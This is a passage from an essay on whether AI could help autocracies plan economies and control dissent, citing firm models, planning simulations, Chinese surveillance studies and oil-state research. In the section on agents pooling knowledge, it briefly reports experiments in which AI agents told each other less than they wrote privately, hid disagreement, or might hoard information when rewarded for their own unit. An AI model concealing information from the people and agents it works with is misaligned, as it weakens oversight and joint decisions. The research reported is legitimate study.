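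For large N, the condition is roughly Kλ > N(1 + α). K units get the benefit of coordination under central ownership, while all N units get the ordinary benefit of working with headquarters, plus the managers' fallback, under local ownership. The table shows the threshold for 100 units and α = 0.2.

| Units headquarters can process (K) | λ must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
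| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If headquarters can process only 10 units, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable, which seems unlikely in most businesses. If headquarters can process all 100, coordination has to make effort only slightly over 20 percent more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to greatly increase this capacity. They cite an estimate that people consciously process only about 60 bits of information a second, while AI models can take in hundreds of pages at once.

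The fall from 12 to 1.2 probably exaggerates AI's effect. The formula compares a headquarters that owns everything with one that owns nothing, but a headquarters that could handle only 10 cafes might own those 10 and not the other 90. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be better even below the threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real firm or country.

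### Evidence from firms

Some companies centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

Large firms have also grown at the expense of small ones. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40 percent. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more than others, mainly in sales rather than employees. But better information is only one possible cause, since investors also bought up many small firms and merged them. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI management directly by letting a Claude model that is now well out of date run a small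 shop, but it failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why control might stay local. AI has little data on rare situations, and people on the spot may notice things that no sensor records. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer (a radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars). Laws may require a human decision, or people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to matter less as AI improves, although they think local decisions may work better in turbulent times.

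Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could have the opposite effect. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-explain knowledge, such as how to market products and run a supply chain, is at headquarters, while local work follows a manual. If AI gave a restaurant owner that expertise, the owner might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could move in this direction, but expect coordination to favor the center where units depend heavily on one another. Their model's prediction of centralization therefore depends on AI transferring knowledge mainly toward headquarters and on coordination being valuable.

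### What changes when the headquarters is a state

Walmart plans inside a market. It knows what a truck or a warehouse worker costs because other firms compete for them. If it stocks the wrong goods, customers go to a rival. Shareholders can replace the executives, and if nobody corrects their mistakes, bankruptcy eventually frees the buildings and workers for other firms.

A government that planned the whole economy would have none of these checks at home. It could copy prices from abroad, as Soviet planners could, but it could not tell from foreign prices which of its own factories to close. Nobody could remove the people in charge of the plan.

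The model also assumes that headquarters and managers first agree on the form of ownership that maximizes their total earnings. Rulers, however, may centralize even when this makes the country poorer. Cuba's government, for example, restricted private firms at the end of 2024, probably for political reasons. The model further assumes that managers never lie, so headquarters gets an accurate copy of their knowledge once it is transferable.

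Goldfarb questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning, but argues that such planning works best within a competitive economy guided by prices. Autocrats could still benefit from this limited planning. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, could use AI to run large state companies more tightly while markets continued to set most prices.

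### A simulation in which the planner wins

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared planning with markets by simulating both in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors. The planner received demand figures that were wrong by about 3 percent on average, solved an input-output system like the one in the two-good example, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market model, 140 firms responded to prices over ten rounds, and prices rose wherever goods ran short. An improved market model had steadier prices and more protection against shortages.

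A scoring program combined 11 kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss. The planner's mean loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the basic one. The planner also had the lowest loss in 100 further simulated economies. A search found no combination of shocks under which either market had a lower loss than the planner, but the search was short.

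Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning works better, and lists several features that favor the planner:

- The program assigned firms to sectors at random. In a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7 percent, had no firm at all, and no firm could move into them.
- Only the planner used the table of what each sector needs from the others.
- The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance.
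- The planner had a rule to protect essential goods, while the markets had no equivalent, such as emergency public purchasing.
- The scoring program treated all of the planner's output as available to consumers. In the two-good economy, this would mean counting all 105 units of good 1, although factories use up 45 of them.

The empty sectors alone could account for much of the gap. With 140 firms spread at random over 150 sectors, an average of about 59 sectors will have no firms, so running more simulations would not remove the problem. But the markets were helped by having firms that could produce goods without buying any materials.

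Fernández Salguero also tested false reporting by having 1,500 users exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 percent. On average, they ended up worse off than if they had told the truth. But the planner already had its own estimate of each user's needs, and the program heavily penalized reports that differed from it. The users also all exaggerated at once while sharing a fixed total, so lying could not raise the average share.

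The scoring formula gives a different result when only one user lies. Suppose a user with average needs exaggerates them by 20 percent, everyone else is honest, and the planner's estimate of that user's needs is exact. The user still gains by lying, receiving 20 percent more and losing less than 2 percent in penalties, because the heavier penalty applies only above 24 percent.

A full run of the simulation took about seven seconds, which shows that the arithmetic is easy. It cannot test whether planners or firms would invent better products, because it models innovation only as a penalty. Fernández Salguero did not fit the simulation to data from any real economy.

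### Whether AI agents pool what they know

A state might instead plan through many AI agents, one in each factory or district. These agents would have to combine their information. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents do this.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three agents private clues to a yes-or-no question. The agents traded a contract that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The clues together were enough to answer the question, so agents who learned from one another's trades should have pushed the price toward the right answer. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the median market probability of the correct answer was close to 1. It fell to 0.73 in a harder kind. In the hardest kind, where agents had to reason about what others knew about what others knew, it was 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

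Letting the agents exchange messages did not help. In 99 percent of the markets, they told one another much less, on average, than they wrote in their private notes. Stronger models released by April 2026 did better on the three easier kinds of puzzle but not on the hardest. People also tend to fail at about this level of difficulty, so the results do not show that human traders would have done better.

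Groups of AI agents can also fail when they only talk to each other. *Consilience* (2026) describes a set of 65 tasks in which each agent has one clue that the others lack. Groups of language models made many of the same mistakes as human groups, such as discussing what everyone already knows and neglecting what only one member knows. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents gave one answer in private and another to the group, and chose which of their documents to share. Discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. Officials who hide their doubts from a dictator cause a similar loss, though they do it out of fear.

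More openness can make outcomes worse. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten advanced models in trading, bargaining and auctions, and told each agent to maximize its own gain. In one kind of auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved about 94 percent of the possible gains when they knew only who valued the good more and who could supply it more cheaply, but 64 percent when they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

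Knowing each other's exact limits can keep a buyer and seller from making a trade that would benefit both. In a hypothetical case, a seller can make something for 40 and a buyer values it at 60, so both would gain from a price of 50. If each knows the other's limit and tries to take nearly all of the gain, the buyer offers 42, the seller asks 58, and they do not trade. But the effect of exact information varied by model and task. In one trading game, it raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72 to 86 percent.

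These experiments show a risk in planning through agents that each look after their own unit, as Soviet managers did. They are weaker evidence about a single system that reads every document itself, or about agents that all pursue the same goal. A single system would avoid the bargaining but would still depend on the documents being accurate.

### The dispute about computation

Supporters of planning have a strong case on computing speed. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, report Paul Cockshott's projection that a modern supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. The projection extrapolates from tests on much smaller economies. Doubling the number of products makes the standard method take about eight times as long, but Cockshott's own method only slightly more than twice as long,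 so a planner could recalculate the plan every day. These plans set totals for whole sectors, but a plan for every factory would be much harder to compute.

Boettke and Candela doubt that computation was ever the main obstacle. They think the hard part is finding out which of the many technically possible methods are worth using. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that optimization does this. Given a list of possible methods, the computer selects the combination that uses resources most efficiently and calculates "shadow prices", which show how much more the plan could achieve with one more unit of each scarce resource. Local managers could use these prices much as firms use market prices.

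Cottrell and Cockshott measure cost in hours of labor instead. Boettke and colleagues object that this is not a fixed measure, because the labor needed per unit of a good depends on how many units the factories make. The objection is weaker against shadow prices because the computer recalculates them with every new plan, though it can choose only from the methods people have put on the list.

Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning is impossible in principle. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each practical obstacle still matters.

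### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know more than they can tell. A good swimmer, for example, may be unable to explain how to swim. Boettke and colleagues argue that business depends on this kind of tacit knowledge, so a planner who has every written fact still lacks much of what firms know. The AI company Thinking Machines agreed in 2026, writing that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local and short-lived and belongs to the people who gained it through their work (quoted in DBx (2026)).

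This objection has become weaker, because AI can learn a skill from examples even if nobody has explained it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service workers. An AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, so the best workers did not have to describe what they did.

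Much useful knowledge still goes unrecorded, especially in unusual situations. AI may also reduce the supply of new knowledge. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who learn for their own purposes also add to what society knows. If AI agents make their decisions for them, people learn less, and society's shared knowledge may shrink. This could happen in a market economy too, but the risk would be greater for a planner who replaced most local managers with AI.

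### False reports

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) concludes that the objection based on computing power is weaker than its popularizers believe, but that the problem of getting truthful information remains. AI can help by comparing reports. A factory that claims to use more steel than its suppliers delivered is either lying or getting steel from somewhere else, and a computer can check millions of such figures every night.

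Managers would adapt, and could tamper with meters, coordinate false reports with their suppliers, or actually waste the materials they had requested. Hidden capacity is even harder to detect, because no delivery record shows how much a factory could have made. Local officials may also have reasons to falsify the data.

Replacing human managers with AI would remove the managers' fear of prison and interest in bonuses. But if the state rewarded each AI for its own factory's results, the AI might learn to hoard information, as Galanis's traders did. Private firms lie to customers and lenders too, though they risk losing their own money or business. False reporting therefore remains a serious obstacle, and reducing it depends at least as much on rewards and punishments as on AI.

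### Changing tastes

Planners can learn a great deal about what people want by allowing a market for consumer goods. In the system Cottrell and Cockshott proposed, shops adjust prices by trial and error, much as Lange's planning board would have done. Planners then increase production of the goods that sell for more than they cost to make.

For example, if apples sell out at a price of 12 and cost 10 to produce, planners order more. As supply increases, the price falls, and planners stop increasing production when price equals cost. Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that this assumes next month's demand will resemble this month's, and suggest using machine learning to forecast changes.

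Critics reply that even needs such as housing vary from person to person. Boettke and colleagues point out that some families want a bigger house and others a bigger garden. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same house, but a weaker one against a planner who offers both kinds and tracks which sells better. Changing tastes look like the easiest of these problems to solve with AI, since even Soviet planners could see without computers that the shops were empty.

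### New products and methods

Austrian economists put the most weight on discovery. Boettke and colleagues argue that recognizing a problem worth solving is a tacit skill, and that central planning reduces the number of people who can use it.

AI that makes research discoveries weakens this argument. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they predict the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers find drugs. A planner could run millions of AI researchers, so a centrally controlled economy no longer has to have fewer minds looking for new ideas. If they were all copies of one model, however, they might overlook the same things.

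A computer can check a proof, but it can't as easily judge whether a new kind of stove is worth making, because that depends on what people will give up to have it and what else the factory could have made. A planner could find out by selling a few thousand. But in a planned economy the same authority might control every factory and loan, whereas an inventor in a market can try another investor if one rejects the idea.

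Soviet industry often had more trouble spreading new methods, such as continuous casting, than finding them, partly because managers who stopped work to install new equipment risked missing their targets. Using AI to invent better processes faster would not change this unless planners also changed the targets.

Boettke and colleagues note that private firms can use AI too, so a planner with AI has to compete with thousands of them. A planned economy could grow quickly by Soviet standards and still fall behind market economies. That growth might be enough to pay soldiers and keep shops full, but perhaps not to convince leaders who compare their country with its rivals that the system works.

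### The choice of what to maximize

Every plan needs a goal, and AI cannot derive the right one from production data. Suppose a tonne of steel makes either one tank or two tractors. If the planner values a tank at 5 and a tractor at 2, the best plan makes tanks (5 against 4). If the planner values a tractor at 3 instead, the best plan makes tractors (6 against 5), even though the factories and the computer are the same.

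In Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), Acemoglu calls AI socialism an interesting thought experiment but only a superficial answer to Hayek. He doubts that AI could gather all the data and do all the calculations that markets do, but even if it could, he would still worry about the power it gave the central authority. His example is the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

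This is a strong objection to giving a dictator a better planning system, but it does not show that the system would fail to keep the dictator in power. A ruler could choose growth as the goal, as China's leaders did after 1978, or use the system to get more weapons or surveillance from the same resources.

### No proof from a real economy

Nobody has shown that AI planning has made any country grow faster. Cockshott tested his method on small artificial economies, Fernández Salguero used invented ones, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rely on firms that operate in markets. A convincing test would compare a country that adopted AI planning with similar countries that did not, using measures of output that its government could not falsify.

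Ova proposes a much stricter test, under which an economy can do without market prices only if it lasts a century without restoring them or collapsing. The Soviet Union failed this test, lasting 62 years by Ova's count, but most rulers would be satisfied with much less than a century.

Governments tried computer-assisted planning before modern AI, but these attempts provide little evidence about growth. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began Project Cybersyn in 1971 to collect daily production figures from state factories. During a truck owners' strike in 1972, officials used the project's telex machines to direct scarce supplies. The project was still unfinished when the military overthrew Allende in 1973.

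The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov spent years promoting a national network to connect factories with planners. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes how rival ministries resisted it to protect their power and budgets. The leadership declined to fund the full network in 1970, and the ministries built separate systems that often could not exchange data.

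## Evidence from AI that authoritarian states already use

No country plans its economy with AI, but many autocracies use AI to police their citizens. This policing may give rulers more accurate information about their country, or it may only help them stay in power without that information. Most of the evidence comes from China, partly because its government publishes many of its purchasing contracts.

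### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from companies that make facial-recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. The police of one city in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population. The researchers compared the contracts with 9,267 local protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

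Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Places with more of the software therefore tend to have more unrest, and a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely a local protest is when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They checked whether weather that favored protest led to fewer protests where the police already owned more facial recognition.

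An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of software, a large but not extreme difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Favorable weather that would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents would lead to six. A similar increase in both software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so it is less likely that the results arose only because well-run local governments had both more technology and fewer protests.

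The estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance in two of its four main versions. Police who bought more software may also have become harsher in other ways, although the result hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. They caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

Police can use facial recognition to identify people who took part in a protest, but it doesn't show them how many people agreed with it. *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (Global Voices, 2026) describes a pensioner in Russia whom the authorities identified from camera footage after he wrote "No to War" on buildings. He received three years of restricted freedom. Such punishments probably deter other people from speaking out, so the government knows less about what they think.

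### Training data from people who censor themselves

AI learns from what people dare to say in public, so Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma applies to it too. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI picked out sensitive posts. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Governments also most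 need censorship to work during crises.

Adding more censored posts barely helped. Suppose 40 percent of people oppose a policy, but only one opponent in ten dares to say so, while every supporter speaks freely. Out of 100 people, 4 opponents and 60 supporters post, so opposition appears to be about 6 percent. Collecting a million more posts would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The government could correct it if it knew what share of opponents stayed silent, but that is what it is trying to find out.

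Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor, improved the software considerably. Free speech abroad can therefore help a government censor its own citizens. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that people inside China use coded expressions that may not appear on foreign sites, which limits how much foreign posts can help.

Modern language models are trained on far more foreign text than the software in Yang's experiment was. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* claims that better algorithms and more computing power cannot solve the problem. That seems right for measuring opinion but less certain for censorship. A model can learn from foreign text what criticism of the Communist Party looks like, but not how many people in Henan province privately agree with that criticism.

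### False alarms and missed opponents

Even with better data, software that tries to predict who will cause trouble needs a threshold for suspicion. A lower threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this trade-off the "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Suppose a city of one million people has 100 opponents of the government, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of opponents and 99 percent of everyone else. It catches 99 opponents. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is an opponent. The other rows below use invented error rates to show what could change that share.

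| Test | Opponents caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of suspects who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent accurate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 99.99 percent accurate | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 99 percent accurate, used twice with unrelated errors | 98 | 100 | 50% |

The last two rows show that much better tests could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can. Such tests are hard to build. Two tests that use the same phone records will probably make mistakes about the same people, so the second adds little. People also adapt by leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang, and software trained on last year's opponents may not recognize this year's.

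A government may also accept many false alarms. In Xinjiang, police use a platform called IJOP that combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. According to leaked Chinese documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. Human review is a weak safeguard in such systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six deployed systems, including IJOP and Russia's Sfera, and found that poor compliance by users could make human oversight meaningless. The calibration dilemma limits a ruler only if wrongly flagged people can make trouble, which a persecuted minority often cannot do.

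False alarms are also a smaller problem during mass discontent. If 100,000 of the million people were opponents, the 99 percent test would correctly flag 99,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 others. More than nine in ten suspects would then be real opponents, but the police could not arrest them all.

### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the health codes that China used during the COVID-19 pandemic. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on their estimated risk of infection. A change of color could stop someone from traveling, entering public places or leaving home. Because the authorities wanted to miss as few infections as possible, many healthy people got red codes, often with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

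Local officials also abused the system. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' savings, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital to protest. Officials falsely turned 1,317 depositors' health codes red to stop them. The city later punished five officials.

In November 2022, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. The government dropped most of its pandemic controls on December 7. The police also pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls until people resist and then suddenly loosens them.

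The health codes are a weak test of that argument, because people were protesting mainly against lockdowns, which would have kept them at home even if every code had been correct. The software was also designed to find infections rather than political opponents. The episode is better evidence that surveillance reveals little about opinion. The government had detailed records of where people had been, yet it kept the lockdowns until crowds in several cities demanded an end to them.

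### Who makes the arrests?

Identifying opponents does not stop them unless somebody acts on the information. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that rulers still depend on people to use force, and that those people can shirk, change sides or disobey. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers, so the country's leaders could identify many of their opponents, but the state did not fire on the protesters in Leipzig. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because its forces shot at protesters.

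AI might make enforcers more obedient. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that rulers can now combine records from separate systems to find and punish disloyal officials. This would weaken Lian's argument, although a ruler still needs someone to carry out the punishment.

AI could also replace some of the people these states employ. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would handle half of federal government operations within two years. This is only a plan, and office work is easier to automate than riot control.

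*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) argues that automation makes rulers depend on engineers instead of henchmen. An engineer could delay an alert or change whom the software flags without the ruler noticing. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than an army, but each can do more damage than a soldier. Governments that rent AI from abroad also depend on foreign companies and the states that regulate them. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30.

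So far, AI has improved rulers' control over dissent more than their knowledge of it. It helps police find people who have already acted, and the fear of being found deters others. It does not show how many people who now stay silent would join a protest that looked likely to succeed. A government with loyal security forces may not need to know this, but one whose forces are wavering could still be surprised by a large protest, and fear of its surveillance may have made the country look calmer than it was.

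### Police contracts, state direction and growth

Repression could help an autocracy's economy if police spending produced useful technology. Beraja and colleagues examined what happened to facial-recognition companies after their first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies released about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

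Contracts gave companies money and access to police data, which they could also use to improve commercial products. The role of police data helps reconcile the finding with Yang's, because surveillance produces better data on faces and worse data on opinions. People can keep their opinions off Weibo more easily than they can hide their faces in public. The benefits to facial recognition may therefore not extend to software that has to understand what people want.

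Chinese leaders direct the AI industry without planning what each company makes. Besides the oversight by Xi Jinping's allies that Kaire describes, the government set targets in August 2025 of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation software could influence public opinion have had to file details of that software with a national registry, and major updates can trigger security reviews. AI models must also follow the party's censorship rules, so they do not answer questions about, for example, the Tiananmen Square protests.

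Even so, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build China's leading models. They compete for customers and engineers and decide for themselves how to design their products. China's success in AI is therefore evidence that a repressive government can direct a market industry, but not that it can do without markets.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much AI has added to China's economic growth. A government research institute put the AI industry's size at about 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 percent from the year before. That is an increase of roughly 175 billion yuan, or 0.13 percent of China's 135 trillion yuan economy. The economy officially grew by 5 percent, so the industry's own sales explain very little of that growth. The industry figure leaves out productivity gains at companies that use AI, which could be much larger but are hard to distinguish from gains with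 other causes. Beraja and colleagues do not provide an estimate either, because they count software products rather than what those products add to output.

### Measuring the economy without asking officials

Local officials still have the same reasons to falsify reports after their superiors buy AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Suppose two districts each have 20 protests, but one reports all of them and the other reports five. Software trained on these reports will rate the second district as four times calmer, and its officials may be promoted as a result. Officials distort economic figures in the same way when promotion depends on growth. Automation can make the problem worse, since leaders may trust a number more when it comes from a computer.

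Automatic monitors can report data without relying on local officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 Chinese air-pollution stations that switched to automatic reporting. Reported levels of one kind of dust immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher, which suggests that officials had been hiding pollution. But officials can still tamper with the monitors. In the city of Xi'an, some stuffed cotton into the air intakes, and a court convicted them in 2017.

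Economic data offer similar checks. In 2007 Li Keqiang, a provincial party leader and later China's prime minister, told the American ambassador that output figures were "man-made". Li said he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. AI could compare many more such records, and do so daily. Satellite images of night lights, which Martínez used to check national growth figures, could help a central government check its provinces. Electronic payments leave a record with both the buyer and the seller, so an official inventing sales would have to falsify both. Such checks work less well for services people pay for in cash, or for the quality of goods.

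China has used an AI system called Zero Trust to monitor its own officials. It compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. The software apparently worked, but the leaders who could have kept it running needed those officials to govern.

AI is therefore more likely to give rulers accurate knowledge of the economy than of dissent, because data such as electricity use does not depend on what people dare to say. A central government could use AI to learn much more about what the country already produces, if it is willing to expose its own officials. But rulers do not always share better information with the people who need it. In August 2023, after youth unemployment had reached a record 21.3 percent, China stopped publishing the figure for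 several months. Its leaders could presumably still see it, but companies and job seekers could not.

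## Growth without citizens' labor: evidence from oil states and the argument about AI

Planning software and surveillance help a ruler run an economy that still depends on people's work. AI that did most of the work itself could give rulers growth without the citizens who now produce it. Oil already gives some rulers an income that hardly depends on their citizens, so oil states offer the best evidence on how such AI might affect politics.

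### Why rulers who live on taxes need productive citizens

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, all from taxes on work. The ruler then bans unions, censors the press and jails critics. Some skilled people leave the country, and others work less or hide their earnings. If labor produces 20 percent less, the ruler loses 20. But if 90 of the 100 came from rents, such as oil income, the ruler would lose only 2 from the same repression.

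A ruler who valued the extra safety at 10 a year would repress only if labor taxes brought in less than 50. The same arithmetic applies to spending on citizens. A school program that costs 5 and raises labor output by 10 percent brings the treasury 10 if all government revenue comes from labor taxes, but only 1 if a tenth does.

Oil usually adds to a country's other income instead of replacing it. If repression cuts a treasury's labor taxes from 100 to 80, it still costs the treasury 20 once oil brings in another 900. The ruler can afford that loss more easily, since it is only 2 percent of the potential revenue of 1,000, but a greedy ruler would still want the 20. AI that replaced workers would differ from oil because it would shrink labor taxes.

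### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The data covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross controlled for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

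A one-standard-deviation increase in oil exports lowered the score by 0.49 points. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Crops also earn foreign currency, but they need many workers and bring the state few rents, so this contrast supports the treasury argument.

Ross also tested how oil might have this effect. Accounting for the share of government revenue raised from ordinary taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and accounting for military spending by 6 percent. Low taxes, patronage and well-funded armies may therefore each explain a little of oil's effect, but most of it remains unexplained.

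The study's main weakness is that it mostly compares countries with each other. The monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula might have stayed autocratic even without oil, and the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent when Ross treated them separately. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this kind of comparison with records going back to 1800. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in eight of them and increase in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also analyzed 163 countries statistically and found no sign that oil made a country less democratic than it had been.

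*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalyzed the same data and objected that a country's own past is a poor comparison. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. It also argued that most of the two centuries are irrelevant, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit for decades after that. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

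The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy. In it, oil producers are countries that earn at least $100 per person from oil, and major producers are those that earn at least $500.

| Period | Oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% |
| 1981–2002, major producers only | 0.74% | 3.51% |

At the rates for 1981–2002, a country without much oil had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within those 22 years. An oil producer had a 29 percent chance, and a major producer 15 percent.

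The timing fits the idea that oil helps autocrats only when they control the money. But the wave of democratization after 1980 was strongest in Latin America and eastern Europe, while many oil states are in the Middle East. Andersen and Ross adjusted for democracy elsewhere in the region, though this may not capture everything that set the Middle East apart.

Their estimates also depend on when they assume oil's effect changed. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even by their figures, oil accounts for only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-rich autocracies.

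Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the literature and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

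These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a regime can last longer without its country's democracy score changing. Good Authority's *How oil helps dictatorships survive* suggests that oil may even spare citizens some of the violence and economic losses that come with repeated regime breakdowns. Since more than half of breakdowns lead to another autocracy, oil could prevent few transitions to democracy and still keep many dictators in power, which is what matters to rulers worried about stagnation.

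### Oil income during an economic crisis

Krishnarajan tested more directly whether resource income protects rulers when the economy fails, and found that it made them less likely to lose office by force. Krishnarajan compared each autocracy with itself over time and used crises in the rest of the world to isolate the part of each country's slump that came from abroad.

The study counts all removals of leaders, including coups in which one general replaces another and the regime survives. The link between crises and removals was also much weaker after the 1960s, so there was less risk for oil to reduce in recent decades.

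Income from resources such as oil may stay steady during a drought or a banking crash, so it probably protects a ruler well against trouble elsewhere in the economy. It probably gives little protection against a long fall in the price of oil. The Soviet Union's oil income collapsed after 1985, and Krishnarajan notes that Venezuela's government seemed more fragile when oil prices were low. Many oil states keep savings funds because their oil income can fall sharply.

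Oil production also needs workers. In late 1978, in the months before the Shah fled, striking Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. Oil prices had been high for five years, but a fairly small group of employees could still stop most of the government's oil revenue.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

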